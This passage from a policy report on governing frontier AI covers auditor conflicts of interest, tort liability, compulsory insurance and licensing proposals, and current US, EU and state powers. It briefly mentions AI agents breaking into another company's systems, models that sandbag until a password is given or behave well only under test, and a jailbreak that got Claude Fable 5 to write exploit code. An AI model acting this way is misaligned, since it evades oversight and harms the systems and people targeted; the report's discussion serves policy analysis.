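California may catch up. Four experts, including Hadfield, advised on a report that the state published in November 2026. The report proposes compulsory verification by licensed organisations, which would have sufficient access to the models and give the state their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. Testing would cover training and development as well as release, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). The proposals will not be binding until the legislature acts.

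| Scheme | Must developers take part? | Who chooses the auditor? | What does a developer gain by passing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulatory markets | Yes | The developer, from a licensed list | It meets its legal duty |
| Ball's proposal | No | The developer, from a licensed list | Nobody can sue it over most misuse by others |
| SB 813 as signed | No | The developer | Evidence that a court may consider |
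| California's November proposal | Yes | Possibly the state | It meets its legal duty |

### Who pays the inspector

Private inspection has failed before when the inspected company paid for it. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that created mortgage securities chose and paid the agencies that rated them. An agency that gave a low rating risked losing the next job to a competitor. The US government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that 83% of the mortgage securities that Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 were later downgraded. Bad forecasts of house prices explain part of the failure, but the agencies had little financial reason to question them.

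The Federal Aviation Administration delegated much of the work of certifying Boeing's aircraft to engineers on Boeing's payroll. Two of the company's 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. A committee of the House of Representatives concluded in 2020 that the arrangement created inherent conflicts of interest. The agency had a sensible reason to delegate, since Boeing's engineers knew the aircraft better than government inspectors did. Engineers at frontier AI developers also know their systems better than government inspectors do.

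AI auditors already feel some of this pressure. Rif Saurous of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the laboratories so that the laboratories keep working with them. A ban on for-profit auditors would not remove the problem, because nonprofits like METR also can't do their work without access to the newest models.

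SB 813 lets a developer pay its auditor at market rates but forbids payment that depends on the result. That rule would stop a crude bribe, but an auditor could still go easy on a client in the hope of being hired again. Rating agencies had the same incentive without being paid by result. AB 1405 bars auditors from negotiating for a job with a company while they are auditing it. An earlier draft barred them from taking such a job for twelve months after the audit, according to the bill's history in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), but the legislature removed that ban.

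A stronger remedy, which California's report asks the state to consider, is to stop companies from choosing their auditors. Good evidence for this comes from a two-year experiment with pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013). Factories there normally hired their own auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other inspectors repeat some of the measurements. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and their factories then polluted less.

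The random assignment and the payment method would be easier to copy in AI audits than the repeat measurements. A second inspector can measure the smoke from the same chimney, but two competent evaluators can disagree about whether a model is dangerous. Companies may also resist random assignment because it would give more outsiders access to their secrets. Random assignment faces political obstacles too. In 2010 the US Senate voted to have a public board assign credit-rating agencies, but Congress reduced the plan to a study before it became law.

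Embedded evaluators are outside experts who work inside a laboratory for long periods, where they can watch training and internal deployment instead of testing a finished model for a few days. This does more to improve their knowledge of the developer's work than to make them independent of the developer. On 12 September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting embedded evaluators whether or not its competitors did, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match the commitment, according to the news agency ANI. Six days later Newsom asked his officials whether California should require all large developers to have verification organisations on site.

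So far the two companies' promises give evaluators no legal right to enter, to see a particular log or to publish what they find. An evaluator who sat near the engineers every day would probably notice more than a visiting auditor, but might also come to share the engineers' outlook. Rotating evaluators could reduce that risk, as could requiring them to report serious findings to a public authority. Ball suggests similar protections for his certifiers, including a cap on the proportion of staff who come from the industry and a requirement that they sell their shares in it.

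### Negligence and strict liability

Courts already have authority over developers through tort law, which makes people pay for injuries they wrongfully cause. In the US, tort law comes mostly from the states, and Ball calls it the country's default way of governing frontier AI. Judges don't need to predict what AI will do, because they wait for actual harm and adapt the law case by case.

The usual standard is negligence, which makes a developer liable if it failed to take reasonable care and that failure caused the harm. One common test compares the cost of a precaution with the expected harm it would prevent. Suppose a month of extra testing costs $50 million and removes a 1% chance of an accident that would do $10 billion in damage. The testing would prevent $100 million in expected harm, so a developer that skipped it would be negligent under this test. In a real case, the plaintiff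 would have to prove those figures, mostly from the developer's own records, and nobody has settled what reasonable care in training a frontier model involves.

Under strict liability, the developer pays for the harm however careful it was. American courts apply this rule to some defective products and to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting. It suits cases where the company knows far more than any judge, because the company gains by finding precautions that no court would think to require. It also gives the company a reason not to release a model that would do more damage than it earned even with every known precaution. In the earlier racing example, liability could supply the missing penalty if courts made a company that raced pay more than 10 in expected damages.

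Strict liability can also discourage useful work. A developer would pay for all the harm but collect only part of the benefit, since much of the value of a new medicine or a cheaper service goes to other people. Ball objects even to negligence claims when the harm comes from a customer's misuse. He compares AI with electricity and the telephone, whose providers do not pay for crimes that people commit using those services. Liability usually depends on what a company could reasonably foresee, and a company could foresee people using intelligence for almost anything they do.

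The comparison with electricity is weaker than it looks, because an AI developer can often see a request and refuse it, while a power company cannot tell which customers are using its electricity for fraud. Developers of open models lack this control, since anyone can download the weights and remove the safeguards. Ball argues that any liability for these developers would amount to strict liability, because they could always have been safer by keeping the weights private.

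His doubts about the courts themselves are more convincing. Most tort cases end in dismissal or a settlement, so few produce public findings or a precedent. Victims receive only about half of the money that defendants pay, compared with an estimated 85% under the federal scheme for vaccine injuries. The first binding standard for training a frontier model might come from a jury with no technical knowledge, in a case with unusual facts. But a lawsuit can force a company to hand over internal documents that no voluntary audit would reach.

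### A harm larger than the company

Even a perfect court cannot collect money that a company does not have. Suppose a firm worth $1 trillion runs a 1% risk of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, but the firm's expected loss is only $10 billion because it cannot lose more than it is worth. If a precaution that removed the whole risk cost $50 billion, society would gain $50 billion and the firm's shareholders would lose $40 billion. The shareholders would do better to skip it and accept a small chance of bankruptcy. After a sufficiently bad disaster, there might also be no working court in which to sue the firm.

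Gabriel Weil, a law professor, proposed a partial solution in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from AI* (2024). Courts would award punitive damages, beyond the victim's loss, when a smaller accident revealed that a developer had taken a risk too large to insure. The developer would then pay for the risk of catastrophe while it still had the money. The break-ins of 2026 are the kind of warning he has in mind, since they did limited damage but showed that the companies could not contain their agents.

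In the same example, the firm's expected payment falls $90 billion short of the expected damage. Suppose the careless practice also has a 10% chance of causing a small accident. Courts could close the gap by charging the firm $900 billion for each small accident, because 10% of $900 billion is $90 billion. The firm could barely afford that. If small accidents were half as likely, the award would have to be $1.8 trillion, which is more than the firm is worth. Weil's method therefore works best for risks that often cause small accidents before a disaster, and it fails when a disaster comes without any earlier accident.

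American law would also be an obstacle. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court indicated that punitive damages should seldom reach ten times the compensation paid to the victim. If a small accident did $100 million of damage, an award of $900 billion would be 9,000 times the compensation. A court would also have to estimate the probability of an event that had never happened, and each side's experts would offer very different numbers. Smaller awards could still make developers more careful, even if they did not cover the whole $90 billion.

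### Compulsory insurance and the nuclear precedent

If the law required every AI developer to carry insurance, a company with poor controls would pay higher premiums even before any accident, and one that no insurer would cover could not operate. Insurers would have a better reason than most hired auditors to inspect thoroughly, because their own money would be at stake. *Insuring Emerging Risks From AI*, a report from LawAI, a legal research institute, recommends compulsory cover for certain uses of AI, strict liability for some harms, and wider punitive damages for uninsurable risks.

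Insurers set premiums from past losses, and there are hardly any from frontier models. They may also refuse to cover developers. In the 1980s, uncertainty about American tort law left vaccine makers, day-care centres and even towns unable to buy or afford cover. If lawmakers require developers to carry too much insurance, they could accidentally shut down the industry, but a requirement low enough for insurers to accept would leave the largest harms uncovered.

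Congress faced this problem in 1957, when insurers would not cover the full cost of a nuclear accident. The Price-Anderson Act, passed that year, requires the operator of each large American reactor to buy private insurance, now about $500 million for each site. If an accident costs more, every reactor operator must contribute up to roughly $160 million per reactor, bringing the total available to about $16 billion. Operators owe nothing above that limit, and Congress decides what further help the victims receive.

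The shared fund gives each operator a reason to care about safety at the others, and victims can count on more money than one bankrupt company could pay. But the limit on liability is a subsidy, because the public carries the risk above it. The limit also preserves the gap that Weil wanted to close, since a $16 billion fund would cover 0.16% of a $10 trillion loss. Frontier developers could afford a much larger fund, but only a handful of them would share it, and one accident might bankrupt the company that caused it and weaken the rest. American reactors also need a federal licence, so the nuclear scheme is a precedent for using insurance alongside government approval, not instead of it.

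### Whistleblowers, investigators and antitrust law

Auditors and plaintiffs often learn where to look from someone inside the company. California's frontier AI law of 2025 protects certain employees who report serious risks, and the state's November report proposes covering contractors and former employees too. AB 1405 bars auditors from punishing their own staff for reporting misconduct. Scott Wiener, who wrote several of California's AI laws and won a seat in Congress in November 2026, wants federal protection for AI whistleblowers. These rules are cheap and don't require anyone to judge which models are dangerous. They would be most useful when managers dismiss a warning, as OpenAI's reportedly did before the July break-in.

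Two bills in Congress would make it easier to sue after such an incident. The AI Agent Accountability Act, from senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, and the CLAIM Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, would let people sue the developers and operators of AI agents over hacking, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). A federal right to sue would let victims in every state go to court. Control of Congress and the White House is about to be split between the parties, so it is uncertain whether either bill will pass.

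Public investigators can act without a new law. An official of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, confirmed to Reuters on 30 September 2026 that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other laboratories. In a legal memorandum, LawAI ranks the FTC's consumer protection powers among the more promising existing means of overseeing frontier models. The FTC can demand documents that a private auditor could only request, and it can act against a company that misled customers about safety. However, its independence is open to question because its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also helps to lead the administration's Super Intelligence Force, whose stated purpose includes keeping America ahead in the technology.

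Developers that agree to slow down for safety may violate antitrust law. Plaintiffs have sued over the companies' alleged coordination to "pace" AI development, and they can argue that such an agreement deprives customers of better products, much as a cartel does when it cuts production. Safety is a weak defence because of a 1978 Supreme Court ruling. The Court rejected an engineers' association's claim that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe buildings, and held that a defendant may not argue that competition itself is harmful. A company may still slow down on its own, and all of them may comply with a law that requires it.

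Outside institutions could reduce the legal risk. Ball points out that an independent certifier could pass safety information between developers that might break the law if they exchanged it directly. LawAI's memorandum identifies the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute that Congress has to renew periodically, as a possible legal basis for an agreed slowdown. Section 708 lets the president approve voluntary agreements between companies for national defence and gives companies that follow them a defence against antitrust suits, so developers that wanted this protection would still need a public official's approval. The memorandum mentions that such an agreement could set the pace at which developers increase the size of training runs.

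## A public regulator licenses development and release

Auditors can criticise a developer and courts can make it pay, but it doesn't need their agreement before it trains or releases a model. Under a licensing law, it could not lawfully do either until a public regulator gave permission, which the regulator could later withdraw. The case for licensing rests on harms that nobody can undo or compensate, such as the theft of a model's weights or deaths in an engineered pandemic. Supporters argue that if such harms are plausible, the developer should have to show that its model is safe enough before going ahead.

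American drug law put the burden of proof on manufacturers after a disaster. In 1937 a company sold a liquid medicine, Elixir Sulfanilamide, after checking its flavour, appearance and fragrance but not whether it was poisonous. It contained a chemical used as antifreeze, which killed more than 100 people. Harvey Wiley, the government chemist behind the first federal drug law in 1906, had already thought that manufacturers should have to prove their products safe, according to Noema's *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence*, but his law dealt mainly with labels. Congress did not require evidence of safety before a new drug went on sale until 1938. *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed plan for licensing frontier AI, begins with this story.

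### From the Senate hearings to 2026

In 2017, the lawyer Andrew Tutt proposed "an FDA for algorithms", modelled on the US Food and Drug Administration, which approves medicines. The idea reached the US Senate in 2023. In April, Jason Matheny, head of the research organisation RAND, told senators that the country needed a licensing regime and guarantees of security before anyone deployed a model. In May, Altman asked for an agency that would license the most capable models and could revoke those licences. In September, senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published a framework that would make a licence conditional on risk management, testing before deployment, incident reporting and control of data.

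Anderljung and colleagues were more cautious that year. They wanted safety standards, registration of frontier models and some means of enforcement. Their options for enforcement included licensing and an authority that could penalise violations without approving anything in advance. If governments chose licensing, it would cover deployment and "potentially" development.

The Trump administration has given licensing little support. In early May 2026, Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, compared a planned executive order on AI to the FDA, but the draft included a clause ruling out mandatory licensing (Görgen, *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal*, 2026). Trump still postponed the order because he worried it would slow American companies. In the version he signed on 2 June, the government asks developers for up to 30 days' access to their most capable models before release.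 Participation is voluntary, and the order repeats the clause against licensing (Tom's Hardware, *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*). A month later, the White House's departing AI adviser, Sriram Krishnan, confirmed there would be no formal licensing (PYMNTS, *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'*, 2026).

Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat, is the clearest supporter in Congress. The framework she released in October would require AI companies to have a public charter and high-risk systems to have federal approval before release, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). Congress would have to approve any company worth $1 billion or more. The framework does not define "AI company", and she has not yet introduced it as a bill.

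Most other proposals in 2026 would let officials stop a dangerous model without requiring developers to get permission first. The bipartisan FRONTIER Act would license auditors, not developers, and let the commerce secretary suspend work that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Lori Trahan, who co-wrote the bill, has said that the federal government cannot verify every model itself and should not try, as quoted by thezvi in *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing Prior To Frontier Model Releases*. *Certified Safe* listed Amodei among the supporters of approval in advance. But the draft bill that Anthropic has since shown to Congress would let officials block a model only if they persuaded a federal judge that it posed a grave and near-term risk, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic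 Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

Requiring a license, rather than only giving officials the power to stop a release, matters most when officials are slow or unsure, because the company must then keep the model in the laboratory until they approve it instead of being free to sell it until they intervene.

### Licences for a company, a training run or a release

A licence for a company works much like a bank's charter, which Jayapal uses as a model. The state examines the company and sets conditions for everything it does, then lets it operate until the licence expires or the regulator revokes it. Jayapal's charters would last ten years, and executives would certify compliance every quarter under penalty of perjury. Officials decide whether to license a training run before the model exists, so they have to judge a forecast. A release licence is easier to decide because they can test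 the finished model.

A release licence does not cover internal deployment unless the law counts it as a release. OpenAI agents broke into another company's systems during a test, which a licence to sell a product would not have covered. A regulator can use a training licence to set conditions on who may run the model inside the company and for what purpose. A company licence can do the same if its conditions cover research as well as products.

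*Certified Safe* combines a training licence with a release licence and treats use by a developer's own staff as deployment that needs approval. It also calls secret internal deployment a "deep" problem that could defeat licensing unless much more work goes into detection. Engineers could copy a model after a supervised training run and use it to design the next one, and outsiders would see little sign of it. The plan relies partly on checks built into chips and partly on employees who report what they see. In 2015, a Volkswagen employee defied his supervisors and told regulators that the company had fitted its cars with devices that cut emissions only during laboratory tests.

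### Which models need a licence

Training compute is a convenient threshold because a developer can calculate it before training starts. For an ordinary language model, the number of operations is about six times the number of parameters (the model's weights) multiplied by the number of tokens (the words and pieces of words in its training data). Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Many models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the calculation counts only those.

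Suppose a developer plans a model with a trillion active parameters and 50 trillion tokens of data.

6 × 10^12 × 5 × 10^13 = 3 × 10^26 operations

The result is three times the 10^26 threshold that President Biden used in his 2023 executive order and that *Certified Safe* adopted, so this developer would need a licence.

Any fixed compute threshold becomes less effective as algorithms improve. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved roughly every eight months. At that rate, a competitor could match this model with fewer than 10^26 operations after about 13 months, and would not have to apply for a license. *Certified Safe* gives the example of a model from late 2023 with 7 billion parameters that outperformed the best model of 2021, which had 280 billion.

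Reinforcement learning makes the problem worse. In this stage of training, a model attempts many tasks, and the training process strengthens whatever led to success. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, which has 37 billion active parameters, on 14.8 trillion tokens. That took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a thirtieth of the threshold. In January 2025, DeepSeek reported that reinforcement learning had raised the model's score on an American mathematics competition from about 16% to 71%. It later put the cost of reinforcement learning at under $300,000, compared with about $5.6 million for V3. A law that counted the operations in both stages would still have missed the improvement, because the total was far below the threshold.

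A fixed compute threshold can also cover too many models as chips get cheaper. Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast in 2025 that between 45 and 148 models would exceed 10^26 operations by the end of 2028. They found that a threshold set relative to the largest training run so far would cover a steadier number of models each year. That would keep the regulator's workload manageable, but a model that could help someone make a weapon could fall below the threshold when a competitor trained a larger one, even though it would be just as dangerous as before.

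A threshold based on capability is more closely tied to the danger. Trump's June order uses one, a classified benchmark that the National Security Agency sets in consultation with other officials. Secrecy makes it harder for a developer to tune a model to the test, but also harder to dispute the result. Since nobody can test a model before training it, a capability threshold suits a release licence better than a training licence.

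A third kind of threshold is based on the size of the company. Under Anthropic's proposal, according to Baker Botts, the rules would apply to a company training very large models if its yearly AI revenue exceeded $500 million or its yearly AI research budget exceeded $1 billion. A large developer that found a more efficient algorithm would still be covered, provided that it still trained some very large models. But a small company that caught up at low cost, as DeepSeek did, could fall outside the rules. The three kinds of threshold work better together. Company size could determine who must register, planned compute could determine who must apply before training, and tested capability could determine how strict the conditions for release should be.

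### One application from start to finish

*Certified Safe* borrows most of its procedure from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which approves new aircraft designs. It describes a hypothetical Federal AI Administration within the Department of Energy. The developer in the example would first tell this agency that it planned to use 3 × 10^26 operations. A board of officials and independent experts would then take charge of the case.

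The developer could not begin training until the board had approved its application. The application would describe the model's design and data, the training schedule, the safety measures and the security of each data centre. It would also predict what the model could do at various points during training, with an error range for each prediction. Security would have to match the predicted capabilities, since a more capable model is a more attractive target for thieves. A developer that overestimated them would pay for protection it did not need, and one that underestimated them would risk an interruption to training.

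Suppose the developer predicted that the half-trained model would complete 20–30% of a set of hacking tasks, but it completed 60%. The developer would have to revise its forecast, and the agency could demand tighter security. If the new forecast pointed to a model that the board would never have authorised, it could halt the run.

During training, the agency and the developer would agree on what the finished model had to achieve and which experiments would show that it had. The developer would run most of these experiments, trying to bring out the model's worst behaviour. The agency would have full access to the model and would repeat a sample of the experiments, without saying in advance which ones, and add some tests of its own.

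If the model failed a requirement, the developer could retrain it and repeat many of the tests, or ask for a narrower licence, perhaps for vetted laboratories instead of the public. The licence would list the permitted uses, and any other use would be illegal. Afterwards the developer would report incidents and retest the model as people found new ways to make it more capable. The agency could inspect, impose fines, and suspend or revoke the licence.

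### What drug, nuclear and aviation regulators get wrong

| | New drug | New nuclear reactor | New airliner |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the regulator examines | Trials of safety and effectiveness in patients | The design, the site, and how the plant would behave in an accident | Ground and flight tests of prototypes against written standards |
| How long it takes | Several years of trials, then 6–10 months of review | Nearly four years for the licences of the newest American reactors, at Vogtle in Georgia | About five years for Boeing's 737 MAX |
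| What happens after approval | The regulator collects reports of side effects and can order warnings or seek withdrawal | Inspectors work at the plant and can have it shut down | The regulator investigates accidents and can ground the fleet |

The best evidence about regulators' mistakes comes from drugs. Nicholas Downing and colleagues examined 222 medicines that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010, and reported in 2017 that 32% later had a significant safety problem, such as a serious new warning, though manufacturers withdrew only three. Trials with a few thousand patients cannot reveal every rare side effect, so even a careful regulator will approve some products that turn out to be harmful. With AI models, the first such mistake could cause the catastrophe that licensing is meant to prevent.

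Slow approval also leads to deaths. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees to pay for faster reviews. Tomas Philipson and colleagues calculated in 2008 that the extra speed had saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, while drugs that were later withdrawn had taken at most 56,000 years. But the faster reviews came with deadlines, and the rush to meet them may have led to worse decisions. Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist, and two colleagues found in 2008 that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to run into safety problems later. FDA staff disputed the finding, but it is still a reason to be cautious about a fixed 30-day review of a frontier model.

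Nuclear regulators face a similar trade-off but have far fewer cases to learn from. The reactor that partly melted down at Three Mile Island in 1979 had received its operating licence only a year earlier. But Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen estimated in 2013 that nuclear power had prevented about 1.8 million deaths from air pollution worldwide, so failing to build reactors can also lead to deaths. How much licensing has limited construction is disputed, since reactors are also expensive and difficult to build. In May 2025 Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to decide on new reactors within 18 months.

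Supporters of AI licensing often cite aviation. *Certified Safe*, published in 2024, counts two deaths on American commercial flights since 2010, with more than ten million flights a year. A collision over Washington killed 67 people in January 2025, but it does not show that the FAA had wrongly approved the aircraft. The 737 MAX is better evidence of wrongful approval. The FAA relied on Boeing's own engineers and exempted the company from a requirement about crew alerts, and Boeing hid what it knew about unsafe systems. Even with decades of experience and precise standards, the FAA depended on the applicant to tell the truth.

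Officials in all three fields have a reason to err on the side of delay. Victims of a bad drug can be identified and can take legal action, but patients who die before a good drug arrives rarely know that having it a year earlier would have saved them.

### When approval works

Carpenter's theoretical work suggests that approval does more than keep bad products off the market. *Approval Regulation and the Endogenous Provision of Confidence* (Carpenter, Grimmer and Lomazoff, 2009) models a regulator that can require a company to run experiments and can veto its product. Neither side knows the product's true quality, but the company has a better idea of it.

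A simplified example shows how the powers work together. Suppose a company rates its product at 3 out of 10, as if it had succeeded in three of ten earlier trials, and the regulator rejects anything below 0.32. The product would fail at 0.30, but one more successful trial would raise it to 4 out of 11, or 0.36, and it would pass. A weaker product rated 2 out of 10 would need two successes in a row to reach 4 out of 12, or 0.33. Without the regulator, the company would have sold either product untested, because it profits from any sale. The veto gives it a reason to pay for experiments whose results are useful to everyone.

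In the model, customers buy more of the approved product because they are less uncertain about it. So a licence might speed up the use of AI in places like hospitals, where managers cannot judge an AI system for themselves. But Carpenter and colleagues left out some of the costs of regulation, and they assumed that the experiments were observable and unbiased and that nobody could predict the results.

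Frontier AI may not meet those conditions. A developer could give the regulator a model that hides its abilities until someone enters a password, much as Volkswagen's cars met emissions limits only in the laboratory. A model might also behave well in tests and differently afterwards without the developer intending it. If the regulator cannot trust the experiments, its veto will still delay products, but the public will learn little about them from its decisions.

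### Objections and replies

The lack of good tests is the most serious objection to licensing. A twin-engine airliner must be able to climb at a gradient of at least 1.2% at a certain point after take-off, and its emergency lights must last ten minutes. Nobody can write a comparable rule for whether a model will deceive its operators. Deciding what a safe model must do and proving that it does so are both deep problems, according to *Certified Safe*, but it argues that standards grow with experience. The FAA added 32 special conditions for the Airbus A380 because the existing rules did not cover everything new about it, and an AI regulator could start with broad principles and make them more specific. This is a fair answer for hacking, where testers can see whether a model gets into a system. It is less convincing for loss of control, where the regulator would have to refuse every model or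 approve some without proof that they are safe.

Another danger is capture, in which the industry comes to control its regulator. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that established companies often seek regulation because it keeps out competitors. David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of pursuing this strategy through "fear-mongering", according to Tom's Hardware's *White House reportedly considers mandatory government vetting of AI models before release* (2026). Published standards, outside experts on the board and limits on officials' later jobs would make capture harder, but they would not remove every advantage for established companies. Carpenter showed in a 2004 paper, *Protection Without Capture*, that a regulator acting in good faith may still favour them.

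The government of the day could also use a licensing office for political ends. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that the administration could use even the voluntary order against companies in conflict with it. Anthropic's requirement of a judge's approval would offer some protection but slow the response.

Licensing would burden newcomers most. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, whose writers have opposed licensing since 2023, cites Vice President JD Vance's warning that restricting AI development would be unfair. But a newcomer would already need a lot of money to reach the proposed threshold. If an Nvidia H100 chip does about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, a run of 3 × 10^26 operations costs about $400 million. A $20 million application would add 5%. Months of waiting would hurt more, because a young company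 has to pay its staff while it has nothing to sell. The burden would also spread to smaller companies as chips became cheaper, unless the regulator raised the threshold.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are harder to license because a regulator that revokes the licence cannot retrieve the copies. This strengthens the case for testing before release, and *Certified Safe* would have testers use the methods future users will have, including retraining the model to remove its safeguards. But few powerful models might pass such a test, so the licence could amount to a ban on open release. Researchers and small businesses would lose models they can inspect and adapt, and an American regulator could not stop a Chinese company from publishing its own. Licensing would protect most when the dangerous capability existed only in models whose weights were private.

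Delay would harm the public as well as developers. A ten-month review like the FDA's could last longer than a model stays at the frontier. *Certified Safe* proposes planning the tests during training to shorten the wait, and a regulator could allow limited uses while it studied the rest. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA Model* would require more evidence from developers, who would have to show a system's benefits as well as where it fails. That evidence would make the value of faster approval easier to judge, but the requirement would also give the regulator another reason to reject a system.

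Whether the delay is worth it depends on how reliably the tests catch dangerous models. Suppose a review costs the public $50 billion in lost benefits, and the model has a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion in damage. A review certain to catch the danger would prevent $100 billion in expected damage, twice what it cost. If it caught the danger only one time in four, it would prevent $25 billion, and the public would be better off without the review.

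## What governments can order developers to do today

Nobody needs a licence to train or release a frontier model in the United States, the European Union or the United Kingdom. But governments have some of the powers a licensing office would have. In June 2026, US officials used a law that Congress had passed for other purposes to cut off access to a model worldwide. The table shows who could do what in early December 2026. It leaves out most general laws on privacy, fraud and competition.

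| | Demand information | Test a model | Stop a release | Impose a fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | European Commission | European Commission, or experts it appoints | European Commission, for models on the EU market | European Commission: up to 3% of worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| US federal government | FTC, when it investigates a company; the president, under the Defense Production Act | Commerce Department, if the developer agrees | No dedicated power; the Commerce Department used export controls in June 2026 | No dedicated fine; penalties for breaching export controls |
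| California | Office of Emergency Services, through compulsory reports | Nobody | Nobody | Courts, at the attorney general's request: up to $1 million per violation |
| New York, from 1 January 2027 | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Nobody | Nobody | Courts, at the attorney general's request: up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| UK | No dedicated power | AI Security Institute, if the developer agrees | No dedicated power | No dedicated fine |
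| China | Cyberspace Administration | Cyberspace Administration, before a public launch | Cyberspace Administration | Several regulators, under cybersecurity, data and privacy laws |

China comes closest to licensing. Since August 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithm before offering the public a chatbot capable of influencing opinion. The assessment mostly covers the model's output, including on politics, and the rules exempt research and models that the Chinese public cannot use. The rules give officials firm control over release but much less over internal deployment. In the UK, the AI Security Institute has tested many leading models, but only with their developers' permission.

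### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 puts basic duties on every company that sells a general-purpose model in Europe, such as documenting how it built the model. Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has this risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the usual American threshold. Developers of these models must notify the European Commission, test the models for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks they find, protect the weights from theft and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026.

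The Commission's AI Office can start by asking a company for documents. If the documents aren't enough, it can evaluate the model itself or have outside experts do it, and can demand access to the source code. If it finds a serious risk, it can require the company to add safeguards or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A company that refuses at any step risks a fine, which it can challenge in the EU's Court of Justice.

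A company with $68 billion in yearly revenue, about Anthropic's rate in the third quarter of 2026, could be fined $2 billion. But the Commission has had these powers for only four months. Before fining a company, it must send its preliminary findings and hear the company's reply, so a lack of big cases this early would not show that it is unwilling to bring them. Models already on sale before August 2025 also have until August 2027 to comply.

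A European recall would have no legal force in California, and the Act would mostly not cover a model that an American company used only in its own laboratory. The EU has leverage because its market is large. Most leading developers have signed a voluntary code of practice that sets out one way to comply with the Act, although Meta refused. Signatories agree, for example, to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model within five days.

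### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, covers companies that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, and puts most of its duties on those with yearly revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish and follow a safety framework, and publish a report on each new frontier model. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to the authorities within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

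California's SB 53 requires large developers to send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months. This matters for AGI because officials could learn something about a model that no customer had seen, although they would have to rely on the company's own assessment.

SB 53 lets the attorney general enforce a company's voluntary safety policy, but the company still writes the policy and can change it if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law would not have kept Anthropic from dropping its pause pledge in February 2026. The maximum fine of $1 million per violation is less than eight minutes' revenue for a company that takes in $68 billion a year, so the bad publicity from a lawsuit would probably worry it more.

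New York's RAISE Act resembles California's SB 53 but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. It also creates a permanent office that can write further rules, and large developers must register with it. The legislature first passed a stronger version that would have banned developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated the ban's removal. Neither state can stop a release, though California's report of November 2026 proposes an emergency shutdown power. Unlike Illinois, neither state requires outside audits.

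### The Fable 5 order

On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department issued the first American order against a particular model already in public use, using a power it already had under another law. Ten days earlier, Trump had signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), an executive order whose measures are voluntary. It includes a clause against licensing, but another clause preserves the powers that agencies already have under other laws.

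According to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic had released two versions of the same model on 9 June. Claude Fable 5, for the general public, had safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer, and only a small group of trusted organisations could use it, for defensive work. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's main investors, found a jailbreak, or a way around the safeguards, for Fable 5. Their prompts led the model to identify several software weaknesses and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

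At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. From then on, the company needed a licence to let any foreign national use either model, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane (*Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty*, 2026). The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off both models for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

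On 26 June officials allowed a group of American organisations to use Mythos 5 again. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocked more harmless requests from programmers. Anthropic promised to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on standards for future releases. Lutnick reserved the right to bring the controls back if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments.

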